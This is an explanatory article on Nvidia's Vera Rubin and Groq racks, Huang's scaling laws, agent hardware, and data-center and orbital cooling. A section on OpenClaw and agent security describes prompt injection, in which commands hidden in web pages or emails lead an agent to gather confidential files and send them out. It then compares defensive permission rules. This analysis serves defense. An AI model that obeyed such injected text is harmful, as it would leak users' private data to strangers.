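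Huang also described a test he calls the "speed of light", which he has used for about 30 years. Before starting on anything, engineers have to work out the best result physics would allow and compare their plan with that instead of with last year's product. He applies the test to memory speed, power, cost, manufacturing time and the number of people on a project.

Huang gave the example of a process that takes 74 days. If somebody offers to do it in 72, he would rather "strip it all back to zero" and ask how long it would take if they built the process from scratch. The answer might be six days. There may be good reasons for the other 68, such as lower cost, but now everybody knows those reasons and can argue about them. Huang didn't say this had happened on a particular project, so the numbers illustrate the method but aren't evidence that it works.

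The test is easiest to see with a chip. To generate one token for one user, a GPU has to read all the active parameters from memory. With 50 billion active parameters at half a byte each, that is 25 gigabytes. A Rubin GPU can read 22,000 gigabytes a second, so it can generate at most 880 tokens a second for that user by the ordinary method. If a real system reached 300, better software might help a lot, but at 850, engineers would have to change the hardware, the model or the method to go much faster. A system that gives each user the fastest response also needs a different design from one that serves the most users at once, and Huang wants to know both limits before compromising between them.

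Cost and staffing have no comparable physical limit, so their "speed of light" is an informed guess about an ideal project, and a demanding boss can guess too low.

### What Nvidia had delivered by December 2026

In March, Nvidia said the NVL72 rack was in full production and would ship in the second half of the year. By late July, some racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius, although Nebius had just received its first, at a site in Finland.

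Reports of manufacturing problems appeared that month. Huang told reporters in Tokyo on 15 July that the claims were "not true", according to *Jensen refutes Vera Rubin's delay* (Hsiao, 2026). The sales figures support him for this rack. NVIDIA's results of 17 November confirm that the NVL72 has shipped. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of sales. That was about 17% of the company's revenue for the three months to 25 October.

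Kerravala writes that the largest cloud companies took about a month to put Vera Rubin into production, half the time they needed for the previous rack, Grace Blackwell. The simpler trays may have helped. Experience may have helped too, since Vera Rubin uses the second generation of the same basic rack, which Nvidia calls Oberon, and customers had already learned to install the first.

The next rack has gone less smoothly. At GTC in March, Huang showed Kyber, a design that puts 144 GPUs in one rack instead of 72. Nvidia planned to introduce it with Rubin Ultra, the GPU due in 2027. It also planned NVL576, a system that would use optical links to join eight racks of the current type into one group of 576 GPUs.

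On 6 July, SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber had slipped by more than a year, to 2028. The cause was the *midplane*, a large circuit board that replaces the copper cables. Compute trays plug into one side of it and switch trays into the other, at right angles. The board is hard to make. According to a technical analysis described by 龙 in *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, it has 78 layers, which the manufacturer makes as three 26-layer boards and presses together, and its copper lines are no more than 25 millionths of a meter wide. Using cables instead would take more than 20,000, four times as many as in the current rack, and would make the rack at least 30% heavier.

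SemiAnalysis also expected NVL576 to arrive late or in small numbers, because its optical links are hard to manufacture. Nvidia's fallback was to stand two current racks back to back and join them with copper. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Kyber AI rack slips to 2028* reports that cloud companies objected to this setup's "odd design and heavy operational burden", and that Nvidia dropped it. According to *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026), that left the company without a proven way to scale Rubin Ultra beyond its current rack. SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia had also canceled the larger version of the Rubin Ultra chip and kept one with about half the performance.

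The Next Web wrote that Nvidia did not comment, but the company had denied the delay by 7 July, according to *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026). Suppliers in Taiwan told Tu that a delay was unlikely to change Nvidia's plans for its chips. *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) quotes the company as saying "our roadmap is intact". Shilov also noticed that Huang did not address the reported delay to the 144-GPU rack when he promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin in mid-July.

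These statements may all be true, because Nvidia can sell Rubin Ultra in the existing 72-GPU rack in 2027 and follow with Kyber in 2028 without missing a date for a chip. In November, Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said the roadmap was "on track", and Kerravala lists Rubin Ultra for 2027 and Feynman, the generation after it, for 2028. Neither date shows when Kyber will ship. SemiAnalysis gave a specific cause and Nvidia's replies were general, so a delay to Kyber seems more likely than not.

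### The case against tightly integrated racks

The Kyber report also illustrates a risk for customers who buy GPUs, switches, network cards and racks as one design. A problem with a single circuit board can delay the whole system. If one part is late, a customer who has planned a building around Nvidia's next rack can't combine Nvidia's GPUs with another company's connection between them.

Dependence on one supplier can also be expensive. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter to October, so it had about 75 cents left from every dollar of sales after direct production costs. Strong demand explains some of that, but customers could bargain for lower prices more effectively if they could easily replace one part of the system with a competitor's.

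Customers do have alternatives to Nvidia. Chu and colleagues describe rack-scale systems from Amazon, AMD and Google, and present extreme co-design as Nvidia's answer to this competition. But those systems are integrated too, so a customer who switches to Google's TPUs would still be dependent on a supplier in much the same way.

The other objection is that a fault in a bigger rack can affect more GPUs. If 72 GPUs share one copy of a model and one fails, the other 71 may have to wait while software moves the work, whereas in an older eight-GPU server only seven would. In 2024 Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training a Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia GPUs, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per GPU, a 72-GPU rack would have an interruption about once a month and a pod of 1,152 GPUs about once every two days, though newer hardware may do better or worse.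 The objection is weaker for very large training runs, where thousands of GPUs work in step and one failure can stop them all, whatever rack they are in.

Nvidia designed the rack to tolerate some failures. Operators can replace a switch tray while the rack keeps running, and the rack can run with several switch trays out of action. The GPUs also check themselves for faults without interrupting the job. These features should help most with failed switches and planned repairs, but they can't prevent a GPU from failing in the middle of a calculation.

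Nvidia responds to concerns about dependence by saying that it opens its designs, and Huang told Fridman that the company opens its platform "at every single layer". Nvidia gave its Blackwell rack design to the Open Compute Project, an organization through which companies share hardware designs. *Nvidia tackles AI factory scaling bottlenecks with open rack designs* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Nvidia added the main designs for the Vera Rubin rack and compute tray in October 2026. More than 80 partners supply parts or build the racks.

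This gives customers a choice of companies to build the rack, and a competitor can copy the cabinet, the cooling connections and the power supply. But it doesn't give anyone else the right to make a Rubin GPU or an NVLink switch, the parts that make the rack valuable. Joe DeLaere, who leads Nvidia's work on AI infrastructure, gave Dotson a more practical motive. He said the industry's real bottleneck was how fast it could manufacture and install AI factories. Open designs let more manufacturers build racks, and every NVL72 needs 72 of Nvidia's GPUs.

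Nvidia's NVLink Fusion program lets other companies connect their own AI processors to its NVLink equipment. A cloud company could use it to replace the GPU, the most expensive part of the system, with its own chip, but it would still depend on Nvidia for the connection between the chips.

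## Racks built for AI agents and the four scaling laws

Huang told Fridman that Nvidia had designed its previous rack, Grace Blackwell, solely to run large language models. The Vera Rubin pod has extra racks for CPUs, storage and Groq chips because it is designed to run agents, and "agents bang on tools", he said. He also expected agents to need far more computation than chatbots and described this as the newest of four "scaling laws".

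### The four laws

In research, a scaling law is a measured relationship between what developers put into a model, such as computation or data, and how well the model performs. Huang uses the term more loosely. His four laws, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript, concern four places to spend computation:

- *Pre-training* is the first stage of training, on a huge amount of general text. Larger models with more data become smarter.
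- *Post-training* improves that model with selected examples and with practice on tasks that a program or a person can score.
- *Test-time* scaling lets a finished model do more work on each question, for example by writing out longer reasoning or trying several answers.
- *Agentic* scaling adds more agents, which divide a task among themselves.

Huang compared pre-training to reading and test-time scaling to thinking, which he called "way harder than reading". People used to tell him that inference would be easy and run on small, cheap chips, which he said had never made sense to him. He compared agentic scaling to hiring, since it is much easier to expand Nvidia by adding employees than by getting more work out of him.

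### Which laws researchers have measured

Pre-training has the strongest evidence. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, a physicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and measured their *loss*, a number for how badly a model predicts the next token. If C is the amount of computation, and developers divide it well between model size and data, their result was roughly:

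loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. In 2022 a team at DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used. This finding changed the best way to use the computation, but the relationship between computation and loss held up.

Post-training also follows a curve, but it levels off. Much of post-training is *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. In 2025 Devvrit Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how the results improve with computation. They could predict the results of a large run from smaller ones, but the curve was S-shaped. Some training methods leveled off at a lower score than others, and after that more computation barely raised the score.

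In September 2024, OpenAI published graphs of test-time scaling in which its o1 model solved more math competition problems as it spent more computation on each one. Equal gains required multiplying the computation rather than adding a fixed amount. Repeated attempts show why the gains shrink. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time and a program can recognize a correct answer, ten attempts succeed 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% of the time. Ten more raise that to just under 99%. Without a way to recognize the correct answer, the extra attempts help much less.

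Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* offers indirect support for both these laws. The research group's index combines many benchmarks, and the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after about April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning, but the timing can't show how much either contributed.

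The agentic law is closer to a description of demand. Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice president, also presented it as the fourth scaling law in CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU Into New Data* (2026), but neither he nor Huang gave a curve relating the number of agents to the quality of their work. In his GTC keynote, Huang estimated that the computation needed for AI work had increased 10,000 times in two years and usage perhaps 100 times. He multiplied them to get a millionfold increase in demand, which he called "the feeling that we all have". Even if he was right, the figure measures how much computing people want, not how much the results improve.

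Adding agents can also make results worse. Yubin Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT tested teams of agents in 2025. On financial analysis, which is easy to divide up, a team with a coordinator scored about 81% higher than a single agent. On planning tasks in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. Amdahl's law suggests little gain from adding agents to such tasks, and the agents also spent part of their effort on coordinating.

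### Agents' work as training data

Huang describes the four laws as a loop. Agents do a lot of work, people keep records of the best work, and developers use those records to pre-train and post-train the next model, which makes better agents. For example, if an agent fixes a bug and the program then passes its tests, the developer can save the agent's steps as training data.

This was his reply to the worry that AI developers would run out of text. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, had said in December 2024 that pre-training "as we know it" would end because there is only one internet. Huang told Fridman that the industry panicked and that the conclusion was "obviously not true". But Sutskever had also named synthetic data, agents and test-time computation as possible ways forward, so the two disagreed less than Huang's retelling suggests.

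Huang expects most training data to be synthetic, or AI-generated, and concludes that computation now limits the supply of data. He argued that most of what people teach each other is synthetic too, because somebody created it and it didn't come from nature. This stretches the word, because a textbook writer usually has evidence from outside the textbook, while a model that generates text from its own parameters may only be repeating its mistakes. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found that models trained repeatedly on the unselected output of earlier models got worse, and that rare information disappeared first.

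So the loop depends on selecting good results. Tests can check a program and a proof checker can check a proof, but nobody has a quick test for a good business strategy. I expect the loop to work best in programming and mathematics, and computation alone won't extend it to everything else.

Research on older data also suggests that selection matters a great deal. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of the public datasets and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs by 3.7. The data had improved because people collected text from more of the web and got better at extracting and filtering it. The experiments used at most a ten-millionth of the computation behind some of the largest models,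 so the ratio may differ at full scale.

### Is computation the "one thing"?

Huang concluded that intelligence will scale by "one thing, and that's compute". Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures on 4 December 2026 that are hard to reconcile with this. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were ahead of every earlier model, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training.

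That is surprisingly little, since the 1,152 GPUs in one Vera Rubin pod could in theory do 10²⁶ training operations in 29 days, or in about ten weeks at 40% of their top speed. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification from Anthropic that the total includes post-training. A reply there pointed out that "most" allows Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

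Outside estimates also show fast algorithmic progress but disagree about the rate. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that developers need about six times less training computation each year to reach the same capability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the figure at 16 to 60 times. A LessWrong reader objected that the high figure depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used huge amounts of computation to make up for inefficient methods. Later models easily beat those. The sixfold estimate is safer and still represents very fast progress.

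Some of Kaplan's evidence fits Huang's view better than it first appears. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training result than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. These examples show that capability depends on more than pre-training. But reinforcement learning and long reasoning also use computation, and Huang counts both among his scaling laws.

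His best defense is that researchers need computation to discover better algorithms, because many of the ideas they try fail. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built this into a model of how long a task AI agents can complete. In their model, growth in computing drives algorithmic progress, so slower growth in computing also slows that progress. They assumed this link rather than proving it, but Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Huang's claim is wrong about the training of any one model, where the method can matter more than the number of operations, but it is much more reasonable about a whole laboratory over several years.

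### Reading the prompt and generating the answer

Inference has two stages that need different things from a chip. In *prefill*, the model reads the prompt, including any files and earlier conversation. These tokens are all available from the start, so a GPU can process thousands at once. In *decode*, the model generates its answer and must finish each token before starting the next.

If the earlier model, whose 50 billion active parameters take up 25 gigabytes, fits on one Rubin GPU, the GPU takes about 1.1 milliseconds in either stage to move those parameters from its memory to its arithmetic units. In prefill, it can use them on a 10,000-token prompt all at once. The arithmetic takes at least 20 milliseconds, so the memory can supply data fast enough. In decode, the GPU moves the same 25 gigabytes to generate a single token. The arithmetic takes only 2 microseconds, so the arithmetic units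 spend more than 99% of the time waiting for data.

Operators waste less by *batching*, or generating one token for each of hundreds of users every time the GPU reads the parameters. Total output rises greatly, but each user gets tokens more slowly. ServeTheHome's *Decoding the Future of Inference At NVIDIA* (2026) describes this as the classic trade-off between throughput and latency, in which GPUs have always favored throughput.

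Batching doesn't help with the KV cache, because each user has a different one. The letters stand for *key* and *value*, two lists of numbers that each layer calculates for every token. To generate a new token, each layer uses a step called *attention*, which compares the latest token with the keys of all the earlier ones and combines their values, giving more weight to the closest matches. The GPU therefore has to read the user's whole cache for each new token.

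A model with 60 layers that stores 2,048 one-byte numbers per layer for each token would need about 12 gigabytes for a context of 100,000 tokens. Reading this data along with the parameters lowers the GPU's maximum speed for one user from 880 tokens a second to about 590. Agents build up long contexts as they read files and tool results, so the maximum speed keeps falling as they work.

### What the Groq rack adds

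The LPUs in the Groq 3 LPX rack keep their data in SRAM, a fast kind of memory on the same piece of silicon as the arithmetic units. SRAM takes up a lot of space, so each chip can hold very little. CRN gives the figures for each chip and for the LPX rack, and multiplying by 72 gives the totals for the GPU rack:

| | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Groq 3 LPX |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 72 GPUs | 256 LPUs |
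| Memory per processor | 288 gigabytes | 0.5 gigabytes |
| Memory speed per processor | 22 terabytes a second | 150 terabytes a second |
| Fast memory in the rack | About 20,700 gigabytes | 128 gigabytes |
| Combined memory speed | About 1,600 terabytes a second | About 40,000 terabytes a second |

The LPX rack's memory is about 25 times as fast but holds less than 1% as much. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would fill nearly eight LPX racks, not counting the KV cache. Huang said in the keynote that this lack of memory had kept Groq out of the mainstream.

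Nvidia's solution is to divide the work:

1. The Rubin GPUs do the prefill and keep the KV cache in their large memory.
2. For each new token, the GPUs do the attention step of a layer.
3. The LPUs do the layer's *feed-forward* step, which multiplies the result by large tables of parameters, and send the answer back to the GPUs.
4. The two kinds of chip repeat this for every layer, and then start on the next token.

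The connection between the racks therefore has to be very fast. At 1,000 tokens a second, a 100-layer model needs 100,000 exchanges a second, which leaves 10 microseconds for each one, including the calculations. According to NVIDIA's keynote transcript, Huang said a special Ethernet mode cuts the delay by about half. Scheduling also adds little delay on the LPU, because a compiler decides in advance exactly when each piece of data will move.

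Buck said that the two racks together produce 35 times the throughput of a Blackwell rack on a trillion-parameter model. The comparison assumes a service that gives each user 500 tokens a second, a speed at which GPUs are inefficient because they have to use small batches. Huang told customers who mainly want high volume to buy only Vera Rubin, and those with a lot of coding work to use Groq LPX racks in perhaps a quarter of the data center.

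### The August speed test

On 24 August 2026 Nvidia announced that the LPX was in full production and had generated 3,400 tokens a second in a benchmark by Artificial Analysis, a company that measures AI systems. Nvidia said this was four times as fast as the nearest alternative. At that speed, an agent that generates 1,000 tokens at each of 50 steps would spend about 15 seconds on decode, compared with almost a minute at a quarter of the speed.

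StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* notes, however, that Nvidia's result came from a private system before release, while its competitors' results came from public services with real customers. A busy service may have to share its chips among many users, so the fourfold lead could shrink once the LPX has customers too.

The test also used a small model, Gemma 4 31B. This open model has 31 billion parameters, which at one byte each would fill only about a quarter of an LPX rack's memory. The long context of 100,000 tokens makes this a fair test of one thing that agents need, but Nvidia promoted the rack for trillion-parameter models, which have to be spread over many more chips. The result also doesn't cover cost or electricity use. Jon Peddie Research's *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference* concludes that the larger test will be the rack's economics, including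 how many models it supports and how busy customers can keep it. Nebius was the first cloud company to adopt the rack.

### CPUs and storage for agents

Much of an agent's work, such as running programs, searching databases and opening web pages, happens on a CPU rather than a GPU. If an agent spends four seconds generating tokens and six seconds waiting for its tools, generating the tokens four times as fast only cuts the total from ten seconds to seven.

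The Vera CPU rack is for these tools. It has 256 CPUs with 88 cores each and can run more than 22,500 separate environments at once, one per core. Each environment is a *sandbox*, a closed-off space where an agent can run code without affecting other programs. Developers also need sandboxes for training, because teaching a model to program requires running the code it writes to check whether it works.

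The BlueField-4 STX storage rack can hold agents' KV caches while they wait for tools and return the caches when the agents resume. Otherwise, the caches take up expensive GPU memory. If each cache is 12 gigabytes, 1,000 waiting agents would fill more than half the memory of an NVL72 rack. Deleting the caches would free the space, but the GPUs would have to process each 100,000-token context again when its agent resumed. Nvidia says the STX rack lets agents generate up to five times as many tokens a second as they could with traditional storage. The gain should be largest when contexts are long and agents pause often, and may be small for short conversations.

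### How much did Huang foresee?

Huang told Fridman that researchers invent new model designs about every six months, while hardware takes about three years. A chip designer therefore has to plan for models six designs away. He said Nvidia manages this by building its own models, talking to every AI company and keeping its chips flexible.

Fridman asked whether Nvidia had anticipated agents by listening to rumors in the industry. Huang answered, "You just reason about it." He said an AI worker would obviously need to access files, do research and use tools. As an example, he said a humanoid robot in his house would be more likely to use the microwave than to beam microwaves from its fingers. He also said that at GTC two years earlier he had described agents that "exactly reflect OpenClaw today".

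The 2024 keynote supports a good part of this, namely the planning, tools, stored data and teams of agents. In Ernest Chiang's unofficial transcript, *NVIDIA GTC 2024 Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, Huang predicted that people would build software by assembling "a team of AIs". A "super AI" would break a mission into a plan and hand out the parts. One AI might fetch information from a company's business software, another might run calculations, and the user could get a finished report every day.

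"Exactly" overstates the match. Huang described components that a company would assemble for its own systems, while OpenClaw is a general assistant that one person can install and ask for almost anything. The idea also wasn't new in 2024, since AutoGPT, an open-source program that split goals into steps and used tools, had become popular a year earlier. Huang also underestimated how much computation agents would need. The hundredfold increase he spoke of in March 2025 was relative to Nvidia's expectations a year earlier, according to BizTech (2025).

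The hardware evidence is also mixed. Nvidia had announced the Vera CPU by mid-2024, before Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code, so work on a fast new CPU began early. But Huang admitted in the 2026 keynote that "we never thought we would be selling CPUs standalone". The chip was ready in time, though the idea of filling a rack with it seems to have come later.

The Groq rack is the weakest example of foresight. Huang told Fridman he had been talking about the "stepping stones" to it for two and a half years. But Nvidia didn't license Groq's technology until 24 December 2025, in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion that also brought over Groq's founders and other staff. Buck told CRN that Nvidia started developing the LPX after the deal. Huang presented it 82 days later and said the chip was already in volume production, so Groq must have done most of the chip's design before the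 deal. Nvidia could build the rack quickly because it reused the modular design of its other racks.

In September 2025 Nvidia had announced Rubin CPX, a GPU due by the end of 2026 that would specialize in prefill for very long prompts and leave decode to the ordinary Rubin. By March, Nvidia had put it aside to concentrate on the LPX, which helps with decode instead. Nvidia had correctly expected customers to want separate chips for the two stages, but six months before GTC it was planning to add one for prefill. The company seems to have been better at changing its plans quickly than at predicting what it would need three years ahead.

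### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, an agent created by the programmer Peter Steinberger, convinced Huang that the wait for AI agents was over. It connects to a language model, opens files, uses tools, runs jobs on a schedule and starts other agents to help. People can talk to it by text message or email. Huang compared it to an operating system because it manages a computer's resources for an agent, much as Windows does for a person.

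Huang called OpenClaw "the iPhone of tokens" and told Fridman that it attracted more attention than earlier coding agents "because consumers could reach it". The comparison makes sense if he meant a product that brings existing technology to ordinary people. In the keynote, he also said OpenClaw had surpassed in a few weeks what Linux achieved in 30 years. He was probably comparing GitHub stars, which people use to bookmark software projects. Stars don't measure how widely software is used, and Linux runs most of the world's servers.

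An agent with access to someone's files and messages can do a lot of damage. Nvidia worked with Steinberger on OpenShell, software that controls what an agent may do while it runs, and packaged it with other tools as NemoClaw. Nvidia's *GTC 2026 News* (2026) lists its main protections as policy enforcement, limits on network access and privacy routing.

### Two powers out of three

Huang told Fridman that an AI agent should have at most two of three abilities at once: reading sensitive information, running code and communicating with the outside world. Companies would also set each agent's access rights through the systems they already use for employees.

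The main danger is *prompt injection*. A model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of tokens, so it may obey a command that somebody has hidden in a web page or an email. An agent with all three powers could then find confidential files, run a program to collect them and send them to a stranger. Taking away any one power blocks that particular sequence, but each of the remaining pairs still has risks:

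| Powers allowed | A useful job | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data and code | Analyzing payroll records on a closed system | The agent deletes or corrupts the records |
| Code and outside communication | Researching and testing public software | The agent downloads something harmful or attacks another system |
| Sensitive data and outside communication | Answering customers' questions about their accounts | The agent sends private information to the wrong person |

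The last pair leaves the biggest gap, because an agent can leak a secret without running code. It can read a confidential message and put the contents in an email. In June 2025, the programmer Simon Willison warned of a similar "lethal trifecta", but his three elements were private data, outside communication and exposure to untrusted content. His version deals with this case better, since an agent that has access to private data and reads email from strangers would already have two of the three elements, and permission to send messages would add the third.

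Huang's rule also makes agents less useful. The agent that investigates why sales fell in May needs all three powers, because it works on company records, runs its own program and searches the news. A company could divide the job, with one agent searching the news and another analyzing the records offline. But if the second agent can send messages to the first, the pair has all three powers again. The same problem arises if one agent switches powers between steps and remembers what it read. Somebody has to check what passes from one step to the next, which uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

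The access rights may therefore protect a company more than the rule does. An agent that can read only one customer's account and write only to that customer can leak very little, even if someone tricks it.

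## Cooling on the ground and in orbit

Almost all the electricity that a rack draws turns into heat. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript, Huang said at 3:51 that extreme co-design has to include power and cooling because Nvidia's computers "in aggregate still consume a lot of power". At 1:20:42, Fridman suggested that computing in space might make energy easier, and Huang immediately replied that the cooling isn't easy.

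### From the chip to the outdoor air

Liquid removes the heat from a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack in stages:

1. Each chip sits against a *cold plate*, a metal block with narrow channels inside. Heat passes from the chip into the metal and then into the coolant flowing through the channels.
2. Pipes carry the warm coolant to a *coolant distribution unit*. There it flows past a separate stream of water, with thin metal plates between the two, and heats the water without mixing with it.
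3. The warm water goes outside to a *dry cooler*, which works like a car radiator. Fans blow air across finned tubes, and the air carries the heat away.
4. The cooled water returns to the distribution unit, the cooled coolant returns to the rack, and both go around again.

Two separate loops protect the cold plates, because dirt from the building's pipes could clog the plates' channels. According to NVIDIA's technical description of the pod, many customers will fill the inner loop with purified water or a mixture of water and propylene glycol, which can last up to ten years.

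The flow a rack needs depends on how much heat it produces and how much the coolant is allowed to warm up:

flow = heat / (specific heat × temperature rise)

Suppose a rack gives off 200 kilowatts, a round number. Its 72 GPUs alone would account for 144 kilowatts at 2,000 watts each. Warming a kilogram of water by 1°C takes 4,186 joules. If the water warms by 10°C on its way through the rack, it needs a flow of 200,000 ÷ (4,186 × 10) = 4.8 kilograms a second, or about 290 liters a minute.

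Fans would have to push nearly 17 cubic meters of air through the rack every second to remove the same heat with the same temperature rise. The front of a rack measures about 1.3 square meters, so the air would move at about 13 meters a second, the speed of a strong breeze.

### Why the coolant can be hot

Nvidia designed its racks to take in coolant at 45°C (113°F). Coolant this warm still cools the chips because GPUs can typically run at 80°C or more, and heat flows from hotter objects to colder ones. If the cold plate and the joint beneath it add 0.015°C for every watt, a 2,000-watt GPU runs 30°C hotter than its coolant. The GPU is then at 75°C where the coolant enters and 85°C where the coolant leaves at 55°C. Hotter chips waste slightly more electricity because more current leaks through their transistors.

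The benefit comes outdoors. A dry cooler can't make water colder than the air around it, and in practice the water stays several degrees warmer. Nvidia's layout supplies the distribution units with water at 41°C. If the dry cooler can get within 6°C of the air temperature, the hottest weather it can handle is:

- with 45°C coolant: 41 − 6 = 35°C (95°F)
- with 35°C coolant: 31 − 6 = 25°C (77°F)

In hotter weather, the operator needs a *chiller*, a large refrigeration machine whose compressor uses a lot of electricity. Northern Virginia has more data centers than anywhere else in the world, and its July afternoons average about 31°C. A site there would need chillers on most summer days with the cooler coolant but on very few with the 45°C design.

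In its technical description, Nvidia says only that this works "in many climates". In Phoenix, which also has many data centers, ordinary July afternoons reach about 41°C. The air is then as hot as the water the dry cooler is supposed to produce, so more fan power won't help. The operator can run a chiller for those hours, spray water on the dry cooler so that evaporation cools it, or slow the computers down. Running a chiller only when needed saves electricity for most of the year, but the operator still has to buy one big enough for the hottest afternoon.

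Investors briefly overlooked this in January 2026. Shares in chiller makers, including Johnson Controls and Trane, fell the day Huang said at the CES trade show that Rubin systems would not need water chillers.

### How much electricity it saves

Nvidia says moving from 35°C to 45°C coolant saves enough power to run up to 10% more Vera Rubin racks at the same site. Engineers measure the power used by cooling and other overhead with *power usage effectiveness* (PUE), the site's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches the computers. If a 100-megawatt site lowers its PUE from 1.21 to 1.10, the power left for computers rises from 82.6 megawatts to 90.9, a gain of 10%.

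The figure is plausible for a site that relies heavily on chillers, but the most efficient sites have less to gain. Google reports an average PUE of 1.09 for its data centers. At that level, running ten percent more computers on the same power would require a PUE below 1, which is impossible.

NVIDIA also claims that a site can run up to 30% more GPUs on the power it already has, and mentions the 45°C cooling in the same sentence. Most of that gain depends on reserving less than the maximum power for each rack, on the assumption that the racks won't all need their maximum at once. The cooling can't account for most of it.

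### How much water it saves

The water circulating through the pipes doesn't get used up. Data centers consume water mainly when they use cooling towers, which evaporate some of it to carry heat away. NVIDIA claims in its updates on the Vera Rubin rollout that dry cooling and closed loops save new AI factories "millions of gallons of water per megawatt annually".

Physics supports this for a site that would otherwise use evaporative cooling. Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.4 million joules, so removing one megawatt of heat for a year takes about 13 million liters, or 3.5 million gallons. Cooling towers use somewhat more because operators have to flush out the minerals that evaporation leaves behind.

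The average data center uses much less water. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that in 2023 American data centers directly consumed 66 billion liters of water and used 176 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. That comes to about 870,000 gallons a year per megawatt. Replacing a typical site's cooling with Nvidia's design would therefore save less than a million gallons a year per megawatt.

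The laboratory also estimated that generating the electricity for these data centers consumed about 800 billion liters of water, twelve times as much as the sites themselves. Dry coolers reduce this larger amount only if they reduce the electricity a site uses. They do when they replace chillers, but when they replace cooling towers, which need little electricity, their fans may use more power than the towers did. The 45°C design makes the trade-off between water and electricity much easier, and its advantage over older designs is largest in places that are mild for most of the year.

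### Getting rid of heat in orbit

Heat can leave an object by conduction into something it touches, by convection into moving air or liquid, or by radiation, mostly as infrared light. The dry cooler relies on the first two. In space, Huang said, "there's no conduction, no convection", which leaves radiation. Pumps can still move coolant inside a satellite, but a panel has to radiate the heat away. He concluded, half joking, that space is big and "we're just gonna put big, giant radiators out there".

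The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives their size:

P = εσAT⁴

*P* is the radiated power in watts, *A* is the area of the surface, and *T* is its temperature in kelvins, which is the Celsius temperature plus 273. The *emissivity*, ε, measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator, which has an emissivity of 1. σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. A surface at 45°C with an emissivity of 0.9 radiates 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 318⁴, or about 520 watts per square meter. A flat panel radiates from both sides, so each square meter of panel radiates about 1,040 watts.

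| Heat to remove | Water flow on the ground | Radiator panel in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 200 kilowatts (one rack) | 4.8 kilograms a second | About 190 square meters |
| 1 gigawatt (5,000 such racks) | 24,000 kilograms a second | About 1 square kilometer |

The panel for one rack would be about as big as a singles tennis court if it absorbed no heat. In low orbit, however, the side facing Earth can absorb around 180 watts per square meter of the planet's infrared radiation, which raises the area needed to about 230 square meters. Direct sunlight is much stronger, at about 1,360 watts per square meter. A dark surface facing the Sun would absorb more than twice as much heat as it radiated, so engineers turn the panels edge-on to the Sun and use coatings that reflect sunlight.

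A hotter panel can be smaller because it radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Raising the temperature from 45°C to 65°C reduces the area needed by about 22%. Chips that tolerate hot coolant are therefore useful in orbit as well as on the ground.

Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, plans a network of AI satellites. Its web page for the network, *Starmind*, lists "superior cooling" as an advantage of space, since satellites don't need chillers, cooling towers or fans. This description is very different from Huang's, though the two are compatible, because a radiator needs hardly any electricity but takes up a lot of area and adds weight that a rocket has to lift.

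The published dimensions of SpaceX's first design, called AI1, look physically reasonable. The satellite supplies its computers with 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak, and measures 20 by 70 meters unfolded. Radiators at 45°C would need about 145 square meters of panel to shed the peak load. Solar cells would need another 440 square meters if they convert a quarter of the sunlight. The total is less than half of the 1,400 square meters inside the satellite's outline.

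Musk dismissed the cooling question as "a bizarre debate about radiators" and pointed out that SpaceX already had 10,000 satellites in orbit, according to *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner* (Griessel, 2026). That experience is relevant, but those satellites mostly relay internet traffic, and each has far less heat to shed than an AI1 would.

### Sunlight and satellite images

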